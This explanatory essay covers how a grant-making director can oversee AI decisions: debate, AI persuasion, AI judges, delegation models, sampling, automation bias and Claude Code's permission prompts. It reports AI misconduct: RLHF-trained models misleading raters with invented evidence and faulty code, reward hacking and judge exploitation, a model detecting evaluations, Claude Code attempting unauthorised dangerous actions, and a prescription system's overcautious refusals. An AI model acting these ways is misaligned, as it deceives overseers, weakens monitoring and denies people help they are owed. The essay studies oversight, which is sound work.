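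The single adviser in these experiments was wrong half the time by design. A real system is usually right more often than that, so the director also needs to know whether checking its answers is better than accepting them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people. Each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult a model that they knew was right most of the time but not always. They got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have got 75% by accepting its answers.

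Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones a checker needs to catch. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results. They concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

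The models in that study are very old, but a stronger system isn't necessarily easier to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four games worked less well as the system got stronger.

These experiments all used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. The director can therefore learn more from them about using debate to check whether a parenting course works than about using it to decide which of two good grants matters more.

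### Training for approval

AI systems often learn from people's judgments of their work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to get higher ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can improve its rating by giving more of those answers.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and a reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. She approves 70 answers, and 16 of those are wrong. After more training, the system is still right 60 times, but its mistakes are more convincing and she approves 65% of them. She now approves 80 answers, and 26 of those are wrong. Her higher approval rate looks like progress, but the share of approved answers that are wrong has risen from 23% to 33%.

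Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training models on human feedback barely improved their accuracy but made people approve their work more often. In the study, 35 people judged answers about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. On one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% after the training. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

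Those numbers now look unreliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the reviewers corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, only that the original study shows how strongly models respond to that incentive.

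Later work suggests that debate could weaken this incentive without removing it. Carro and colleagues describe two training experiments from 2026. In one, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. The other gave the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure) compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. The director can protect herself a little by not using her approval rate to measure the system's quality. A sample of decisions that an expert checks without a time limit would be a better measure.

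### Why a persuaded judge isn't an informed one

A system can persuade a judge without having learned to exploit her in particular, because current models are very persuasive in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI shifted their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

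In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3p.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. People were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). False claims left people feeling that they had learned a lot, just as true ones did.

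These people weren't trying to catch errors, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A director checking a list would probably be more careful. The effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that doesn't help a director who approves the grants the same afternoon.

Being persuaded of an answer is evidence for it only if the person would have been less likely to be persuaded of a wrong one. The COVID-19 experiment gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. When the single adviser was right and the judge initially disagreed, the judge switched 75% of the time. When the adviser was wrong and the judge had started with the right answer, the judge still switched 51% of the time. So someone who thought the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong, and then learned that it had changed the judge's mind, should be only about 60%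 confident that it was right. The judges themselves may have been much more confident.

An informed judge has evidence that would be different if the answer were wrong. If the system persuades the director by citing £200 saved per family, she can check that figure in the charity's records, and a different figure there would count against the grant. But if it persuades her with a long description of how much debt harms families, that description would have been much the same whichever grant was better. She could ask the system to argue for the other applicant too and see whether she finds that equally convincing. She could also limit the length of its replies. Carro and colleagues limited their debaters to 100 words a turn so that people would stay attentive, and Hackenburg's results suggest that a limit would also remove much of a system's persuasive advantage.

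### AI as a judge of conceptual work

If people are so easy to persuade, perhaps an AI should do the judging. AI judgment works best where someone can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Public tests already measured these behaviours, and the best methods reduced them significantly. But a researcher also has to decide which projects are worth starting, and has no test to run at that point.

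In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make that decision as experts do. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preference 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

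A score of 60% means getting about 55 of the 92 pairs right, while guessing would get 46. The margin of error is roughly plus or minus ten percentage points, so even the best model was hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at other work. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, so luck could explain their results.

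The labels record which projects experts preferred, and nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out better. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, the experts' estimated agreement was only 53%. So TASTE is good evidence that the models it tested can't stand in for these experts, but weaker evidence that the models' judgment is worse.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided part of this problem by having an AI system attempt the experiments. Six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments, and AI auditors judged the results. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than the first experiment each model wrote down. The models still produced many worthwhile experiments.

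Choosing between two good grants is more like choosing between research proposals than fixing a fault that a test can measure. The director would probably benefit from asking an AI for considerations she has missed and for the best case against her choice. She has much less reason to let it make the choice. If she does use an AI judge, she should first check how often it agrees with people whose judgment of grants she trusts, on cases it hasn't seen, because its scores in mathematics or programming don't show how well it judges grants.

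### Who checks the checker?

A critic can be wrong, so someone has to check the critic. If another AI does that, someone has to check it too. This is a problem if the last question is as hard as the first, but not if each check is easier than the one before, as when a debate about 1,024 items comes down to a single item that a person can look up.

One response is to use independent systems. Suppose the system that chose the grants made 100 errors and a critic missed 20 of them. A second critic that also misses a fifth of errors, independently of the first, would miss only four of those 20. A copy of the first critic with the same blind spots would miss all 20.

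In Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges, panels of seven copies of one model mostly followed the majority. After discussion, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and corrected wrong ones only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies and gave them different personas, those figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to accuracy. The director should therefore prefer two different critics to ten copies of one, and should read both critics' answers before showing either critic the other's.

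The director can also test the critic on cases with known answers. She could put ten errors into old applications, such as a wrong total or a charity that no longer exists, and count how many the critic finds. In a similar method called sandwiching, researchers give non-experts an AI's help with a task and then have experts mark the result. If the critic finds nine of the ten errors, the director has some reason to trust it on errors of that kind. It might still be poor at noticing that the system gave too little weight to a large benefit for one family. That is harder to test, because it is hard to plant such an error unless people already agree that it is one.

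Some people think the regress comes from demanding too much verification. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen points out that scientists constantly depend on results they have never reproduced. This is reasonable because other people can scrutinise the work and hold its authors responsible. Koskinen thinks we can rely on AI systems but can't trust them in this way, because nobody can hold an AI responsible.

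A more optimistic view is that we need trust, but an AI doesn't have to be a moral agent to earn it. General principles never settle every case, so an AI judge needs discretion in applying them. On this view, people can trust it to use that discretion if it can handle cases that the principles leave open, if it treats unusual cases in a stable and predictable way, and if people can find and correct its mistakes.

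This is close to how a foundation treats a good accountant. The trustees don't redo the accounts, but they know the accountant's methods and can correct mistakes. Checking an AI judge this way could save the director a lot of work, because one careful investigation would cover thousands of its verdicts.

Someone still has to check whether the conditions hold. An AI judge could be stable and predictable while making the same moral mistake every time, and nobody can correct a mistake they haven't noticed. Tests may also mislead if the system can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested. To trust an AI judge on these terms, the director would have to look at its past mistakes, and at whether anyone caught them, before she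 stopped reading its individual verdicts.

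## How much to check, and when not to delegate

A director who ran every check described so far on every application would save little or no effort compared with reading all 200 herself. She can do each piece of the work herself, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it and accept the result unchecked. The best choice depends on how accurate she and the system are, how good she is at catching its mistakes, and how much effort each option takes. Her interests also differ from the foundation's, because she puts in the effort while the foundation bears most of the loss from a bad grant.

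### A model of the choice

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker has one task that either succeeds or fails. She chooses how likely she is to delegate it to an AI system and how hard to check the result if she does. If she catches an error, she redoes the task herself, ignoring the AI's answer.

Suppose the task is to decide whether one application deserves a grant. The director is the worker and her foundation is the institution. The table uses the paper's default numbers, except for the cost of doing the task oneself, which the paper varies and this example sets at 1.5. The numbers were chosen to illustrate the model and were not measured.

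| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Probability that she delegates the task | She chooses, from 0 to 1 |
| s | Effort she puts into checking | She chooses, from 0 to 1 |
| p_w | Her chance of success if she does the task herself | 0.75 |
| p_a | The AI's chance of success | 0.65 |
| φ(s) | Her detection rate: the chance that she catches an AI error with effort s | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| α | Her skill at checking | Varies |
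| C_w | Her cost of doing the task | 1.5 |
| C_a | The cost of having the AI do it | 0 |
| C_v(s) | Her cost of checking with effort s | s |
| b_W and ℓ_W | Her benefit from success and loss from failure | 8 and 6 |
| b_I and ℓ_I | The institution's benefit from success and loss from failure | 14 and 12 |
| ξ | The weight the institution gives to her costs | 0.3 |

The probability of success is:

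p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The three terms are the three ways to succeed. She does the task herself and gets it right, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and she catches the error and then gets it right. The expected cost is:

cost(d, s) = d[C_a + C_v(s)] + [1 − d + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)]C_w

If she delegates, she pays for the AI's work and for her checking. She also pays C_w whenever she does the task herself, either from the start or after catching an error. The worker's utility, which measures how well things go for her, and the institution's are:

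U_W(d, s) = b_W·p(d, s) − ℓ_W(1 − p(d, s)) − cost(d, s)

U_I(d, s) = b_I·p(d, s) − ℓ_I(1 − p(d, s)) − ξ·cost(d, s)

She chooses d and s to make U_W as large as possible. The institution has to live with the resulting U_I.

If the director does the task herself, her utility is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 1.5 = 3.0, and the foundation's is 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 7.05. If she delegates it and doesn't check, hers is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, and the foundation's is 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9. She accepts a ten-point drop in the chance of success, which lowers her utility by 1.4, to save 1.5 in effort. The same drop lowers the foundation's utility by 2.6, and her lighter workload raises it by only 0.45.

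She could delegate and check. Catching an error gives her a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, which is worth 10.5 to her, or 9 after subtracting 1.5 for redoing the task. The AI fails 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 3.15 per task. When she starts checking, each unit of effort raises her detection rate by 2α, which is worth 6.3α to her. Each unit also subtracts 1 from her payoff, so checking is worthwhile only if α is above about 0.16.

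| What the director does | Chance of success | Her utility | Foundation's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 3.0 | 7.05 |
| Weak checker (α = 0.1): delegates, doesn't check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Middling checker (α = 0.25): delegates, checks with s ≈ 0.51 | 70% | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Strong checker (α = 1): delegates, checks with s ≈ 0.755 | 81% | 4.2 | 8.7 |

The strong checker catches 60% of the AI's errors, and both she and the foundation do better than they could without the AI. The middling checker makes a real effort and catches 20%, but the foundation would still be better off if she had done the task herself. With these numbers, the foundation gains from delegation only if α is above about 0.38, where she catches just over a third of the errors. So a foundation can know that its director checks the AI's work without knowing whether delegation is helping.

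Telling a weak checker to try harder doesn't solve the problem either. Even if she made the maximum effort in the model, she would catch only 17% of errors and the foundation's utility would be 5.7. The foundation would do better by asking her to read the application herself or by finding someone better at checking.

### Small changes and sudden switches

In the model, the director delegates either all her work or none of it. For a given amount of checking, each extra percentage point of delegation changes her utility by the same amount, so if delegating some work benefits her, delegating all of it benefits her more. A director who is weak at checking does everything herself if doing a task lowers her utility by 1.39, and delegates everything if it lowers her utility by 1.41. At 1.4 her utility is the same either way, but delegating reduces the foundation's utility from 7.08 to 4.9.

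A better AI can therefore make the foundation worse off. If the AI were right 60% of the time, a weak checker would do the task herself and the foundation would get 7.05. If the AI improved to 70%, she would delegate without checking and the foundation would get 6.2. She switches to delegating once the AI is right more than about 64% of the time, but the foundation benefits from the switch only above about 73%.

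The director here knows how accurate the AI is and does what is best for her. If she overestimates its accuracy, she can hurt herself too. Suppose doing the task herself lowers her utility by only 1.0, and she thinks the AI is right 70% of the time when it is really right 65%. She expects a utility of 3.8 from delegating but gets 3.1, less than the 3.5 she would have got by doing the task herself.

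Huang and colleagues tested whether the sudden switches depend on their simplifying assumptions. When they added a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegated only part of their work and the change became gradual. Some institutions still lost out because workers cared less about the result than the institutions did. A foundation should therefore probably expect real people to change their habits more gradually than in the model, but for the same reasons.

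One remedy is to reward checking directly. A reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would lower the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile from about 0.16 to 0.13. Some people would then start checking, though not the weak checker in the example. The reward works only if the foundation can see how much effort people actually make.

### When nobody has defined an error

The model's most important assumption is that everyone knows what counts as success. To show how to estimate the model's quantities from data, Huang and colleagues used a dataset of chest X-rays. They counted a diagnosis as successful if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. For one clinician with 38 usable cases, the success rate was 44.7% for the clinician alone, 36.8% for the AI alone and 39.5% for the clinician with the AI's help. From these rates they inferred that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

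The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases. The estimated detection rate therefore depends on a difference of one case, and would have been zero if that case had turned out differently. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

They also excluded cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI, because the model assumes that a checker never raises a false alarm, though real checkers do. If the director wrongly rejects 20% of the AI's correct answers and replaces them with her own, which are right 75% of the time, the overall chance of success falls by about 3.3 percentage points. The middling checker had gained only 5.3 points by catching errors, so she would lose more than half of her gain.

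Even so, a radiologist can at least compare a diagnosis with other experts' labels. There are no labels that everyone accepts when the director chooses between debt advice for 50 families and intensive work with one. If she defines an error as any departure from her own considered verdict, she is right by definition, so p_w is 1. Under the model, she should then do the task herself, for a utility of 6.5 rather than 3.1. If she defines an error as a departure from the trustees' verdict, her own success rate might be no better than the AI's, and the recommendation could reverse with the same applications and the same AI.

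The model is more useful for the factual parts of her work, such as checking whether an applicant's accounts add up, because there she can estimate every quantity it uses, including her own skill at catching errors.

### What a clean sample shows

Most people don't check everything, so they need to know what they can conclude from a sample. If someone checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed errors by chance. A common approach is to find the error rate at which a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 5% of the time, and treat that rate as the upper limit.

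If r is the true error rate, q is the share of errors the checker catches, and n is the number of outputs checked, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − qr)ⁿ. A perfect checker (q = 1) who reviews 300 outputs has a 5% chance of finding no errors when r is about 1%. A checker who catches only a fifth of errors has the same chance when r is about 5%, so the same clean result allows an error rate five times as high.

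| Outputs checked, no errors found | Upper limit if she catches every error | If she catches half | If she catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 28% | 70% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The first row is discouraging for the director. If she reads all 20 grants on a list and finds nothing wrong, how sure she can be about those 20 depends on her detection rate, and she has only weak evidence about how the system will do next year. If she can't recognise a certain kind of error, q is zero for that kind, and no sample is large enough to reveal it. She can estimate q for some kinds by planting errors, as she did to test an AI critic. The next section covers how often people catch errors in real work.

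Sampling is also the only practical way to check the applications the system rejected. Suppose 23 of the 180 rejected applications were better than something on the list. If the director read 20 of the 180 at random, which would take her ten hours, she would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing none of the 23. If she did read one, she would still have to recognise that it was better.

Utah is using samples like these to decide how much to check Doctronic's AI system, which can renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the company requires doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone. If the doctors found no errors in 250, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2% if they caught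 every error and 6% if they caught a fifth of them. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a further 1,000 reviews after the fact.

The error rate in the early results depends on what counts as an error. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in its first five months, and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the disputed recommendations, which raised the share that at least one doctor considered appropriate to 97%. The error rate is 9% if one doctor's objection counts as an error and 3% if both must object. The second review could only improve the system's score, because it covered only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned. The reviewers were also Doctronic's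 own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Reducing the checks as evidence builds up makes sense if the cases stay similar. When the company adds new drugs or adjusts the system to approve more requests, some of the old evidence stops applying, so the company should check more cases again.

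How much to check depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. Suppose the system makes an error in 10% of cases, each error would waste the whole grant, and the director catches half of the errors by spending half an hour on each case. Checking a £10,000 grant then saves £500 on average. Checking a £500 grant saves £25, which may be less than her time is worth. She should therefore check all the large grants and a sample of the small ones, unless a mistake on a small grant could do harm beyond the wasted money.

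### Checking as the scarce resource

The director's problem could become more common as AI gets cheaper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that the supply of human checking will limit how much people gain from AI. They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is:

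cost to verify = w × t / S

Here, w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes to learn whether the result is right, and S is the checker's relevant experience. A programmer finds out in moments whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good investment.

Suppose w is £50 an hour, t is three hours and S is 2. Verification costs £75, so someone with a budget of £100 can afford it. If checkers lose half their experience, S falls to 1 and the cost doubles to £150, which is over the budget. Cheaper computing wouldn't lower the cost, because the formula doesn't include the price of computing.

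Work falls into four zones, depending on how much it costs to automate and to verify. In the "safe industrial zone", a task is cheap to automate and affordable to verify, like sorting applications by cost per child. In the "runaway risk zone", a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, like choosing the 20 grants that will do the most good. The other two zones contain work that is still expensive to automate, whether or not people can verify it.

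Catalini, Hui and Wu expect the runaway risk zone to grow and businesses to use AI there anyway. A company that skips verification keeps the savings, while other people bear some of the losses when something goes wrong. Similarly, the director in the first model delegates without checking because most of the loss falls on the foundation. Making companies liable for the damage would give them a reason to spend more on verification.

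They also suggest limiting how much work AI does to suit how much of it people can verify. In their model, the amount of harmful work that gets through is (1 − τ)(1 − v)L, where L is the amount of work the AI does, v is the share that people can verify, and τ is how closely the AI follows what people intended, from 0 to 1. Suppose τ is 0.8, v is 0.75, and the foundation can tolerate ten uncaught bad decisions. Then 5% of the AI's decisions are bad and go uncaught, so it can make 200 decisions within that limit. If the director can verify only half of the AI's work, it can make only 100.

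The numbers in these examples are invented, and the paper doesn't estimate its own from data either. Its prediction that the gap will widen follows from the assumption that computing power will keep growing faster than human experience. If AI also makes checking much easier, for example by producing machine-checkable proofs or pointing to flaws that people can confirm, the gap could narrow in some fields. The paper says better tools would help but doesn't estimate how much.

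The formula for the cost of verification is also debatable. It assigns a high cost to checking any judgment whose outcome takes years to appear, but a specialist might spot a fatal flaw in a five-year parenting programme within an hour. The model allows for this only by giving the specialist a large S, and there is no standard way to measure S.

The argument is still a useful warning against measuring success by output. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray reports Catalini's advice that companies expand automation only as fast as they can trust it. The director, for example, might use the system on 50 applications in the first year, even though it could rank all 200 in an afternoon.

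### Outputs that nobody on hand can check

Sometimes neither the director nor anyone she can consult can tell whether an output is good. She can first try to shrink the part that no one can check. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes a rule from Tomašev and colleagues, "contract-first decomposition", which is to keep splitting a task until some reliable method can verify each part. But even after splitting the task, she still has to weigh 50 small benefits against one large one, so she has to decide what to do about that judgment.

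She could limit the system to following explicit instructions, since anyone with the instructions and the data can check whether it followed them. Doctronic's system has limits of this kind. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Catalini, Hui and Wu similarly recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system falls back on cautious default behaviour when oversight weakens.

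The drawback is that somebody has to write a good rule, and the director may have wanted the system's judgment because she couldn't write one. A rule based on cost per child would be easy to check and would lead her to fund the leaflets. Narrow instructions therefore suit work where a competent person could write the rule but lacks the time to apply it. They are less suitable when the right answer depends on details nobody foresaw.

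The director could also allow only actions that she can undo. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and want stricter limits on authority for irreversible actions. She could treat the system's list as a draft, or pay a new grant in four instalments and stop if the project goes badly. A mistake then does less damage, and she has time to learn more before paying the rest.

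But being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices that it should be undone. Paying in instalments would protect the foundation from a charity that never delivers its course, but not from a system that consistently undervalues large benefits to a few families, because every project on the list might go well. Some decisions are also harder to reverse than they look. A rejected charity may have closed by the time the director changes her mind, so a rejection can be more permanent than a grant.

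She could also rely on the system's record in similar cases, as people do with surgeons, whose individual decisions they can't judge. Herrmann and colleagues showed that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, but they also propose a way to decide whether to trust it with one kind of decision. Under their method, she would add up the expected losses from bad applications the system would fund and good ones it would reject, weighting each loss by its size and by how often such cases are likely to arise. If she and the system would face the same cases, she should delegate when its total is no higher than her own. This standard is much easier to meet than near-perfect alignment.

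However, a record is little help with value judgments that nobody could score. The cases may also change. Once applicants learn what the system favours, they will write for it, and its success with old applications will be weaker evidence of how well it will judge new ones. A short record also reveals little about rare disasters. If a system makes a catastrophic mistake once in every 1,000 cases, it has a 74% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. Relying on a record therefore makes most sense when decisions are frequent and similar, people eventually see the results, and no single mistake would be catastrophic.

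Finally, she could decline to delegate. This is the safest choice if a competent person could do the work and a mistake would cause severe, permanent harm. It may also be the cheapest, since Tomašev and colleagues point out that monitoring an AI closely enough for a high-stakes task can cost more than giving the task to a human. Doctronic left injectable drugs out of its first list for safety, though it hopes to add some later.

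Refusing can also do harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody sees the help people would have received. In Utah, the system declined to renew 28% of prescriptions and referred those patients to a doctor. The reviewing doctors thought 31% of these refusals, or about nine in every 100 requests, were overly cautious. Some of those patients may have waited longer or paid more for a drug they should have kept taking. Stanford Health Policy notes that provider shortages and high costs already make it hard for some patients to get renewals.

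These drawbacks don't settle whether the pilot is worthwhile. Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, complaining that it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, but that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot measures benefits mostly in later phases, so stopping it early would have prevented the state from finding out whether it helps.

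Whether the director should decline depends on what she would do instead. Suppose 40 of the 200 applications are excellent. If she has only ten hours and reads 20 at random, she will find about four excellent ones and have money left for 16 more grants. If half the grants on the system's list are excellent, it contains ten, even though she can't tell which ten. In the model's extension for workers without enough time to do the task themselves, delegating without checking leaves the institution worse off than if they had done the work, which they had no time to do. If the foundation could pay someone for the full 100 hours, that comparison would be fair, and she would have a much stronger case for declining.

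## Keeping approval from becoming a rubber stamp

When the director delegates the choice of grants and then checks the list, her check protects the foundation only if she could have rejected a bad list because of it. Approving a list without examining it that closely is rubber-stamping. Her trustees can't easily detect this, because her signature looks the same after ten minutes of reading as after ten hours. She may not notice it herself, because people usually stop paying attention without deciding to.

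### Why people approve without looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or to miss what it leaves out, despite evidence to the contrary. Suppose the system's summary says that a charity runs 12 family centres, while the application says it has closed eight of them. The director might read both and still remember 12. If the summary also omits that the charity's accounts are two years late, she may not think to check the dates. The same tendency can be fatal. In 2018, a self-driving Uber whose software made no allowance for jaywalkers killed a pedestrian. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues recount in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) that police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the human driver had paid more attention to the road.

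People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. This anchoring happens with human advice as well as with AI. A director who would have scored an application five out of ten on her own may give it seven after seeing the system's score of eight, and believe she judged it independently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

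Mitchell and colleagues also describe approval fatigue, in which people who get one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. After 50 harmless requests, people reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, and reading it carefully starts to feel like a waste of effort.

Time pressure makes careful reading even harder. If the trustees set aside 40 minutes for the director's list, they have two minutes for each grant, while reading an application carefully takes half an hour. They can ask about anything that looks odd in the summary, but they won't find an error that appears only in the full application.

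Approving is usually easier than rejecting. If the director rejects a grant, she has to explain why and find a replacement among 180 applications she hasn't read, whereas approving it takes no further work. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and endorsement from managers can make it rational for officials to rely on a system. If so, telling them to be more careful won't change much.

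A more accurate system can also make people less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and gave some of them AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, spent less time on the CVs, and were more likely to choose the AI's preferred candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. In Huang and colleagues' model, a better AI could leave an institution worse off because its workers stopped checking, and this experiment suggests something similar can happen with real professionals.

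### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic has tested how well people check one request after another. Its AI system Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Before running a command, it can show a permission prompt asking the user to approve or reject it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

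The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. The decline fits approval fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

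Anthropic's figures also imply how often the testers and the automated check caught the same commands:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. They did worse on these commands than on the rest. Requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

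In normal use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used a mode that bypasses the prompts or turned them off for a whole class of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also looked at sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, Anthropic didn't randomly assign these users to a mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

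The study compares the check with typical users, not careful ones. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The company acknowledged that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

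Spotting a dangerous command is also very different from judging values. Programmers who stop to think will mostly agree that a command is dangerous, but colleagues may still disagree about debt advice and intensive family work after thinking it over. The study is therefore good evidence that people miss errors they could have recognised, but much weaker evidence about errors they could not have recognised even if they had stopped to think.

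### Asking about plans instead of steps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan is usually about what the user wants done, which they know well. A permission prompt interrupts them for approval of a technical step in work they have already requested.

This suggests asking people a few large questions instead of many small ones. The director could approve the system's interpretation of "early help" before it ranks anything, as in Herd's "do what I mean and check", and then decide the five closest cases herself. She would make six decisions, compared with 200 if the system asked her to confirm its score for every application.

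However, the gap between plans and prompts doesn't show that people are good at checking plans. Plans may need changing more often than commands do, and people may reject a sound plan because they thought of one they like better. Nobody planted errors in the plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, and they could be rejecting many good plans while approving many bad ones.

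A system may also depart from a plan someone has approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an AI agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the director approves a definition of early help, she still needs to check that the system used it, for example by comparing ten of its scores with the applications.

### Confidence and competence

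People may also approve too readily because they think they would notice an error. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, not all the same people. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. In each wave, participants tried four mathematical problems, with ChatGPT if they wanted, and reported whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

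On the hardest problem, which was to maximise a profit under several constraints, people became much more confident between the first and third waves without becoming more accurate. In the first wave, 63.6% thought the solution was correct, and 50% of the answers were. In the third, 93.8% thought it was correct and 80% said they could prove it, but only 47.8% of the answers were right.

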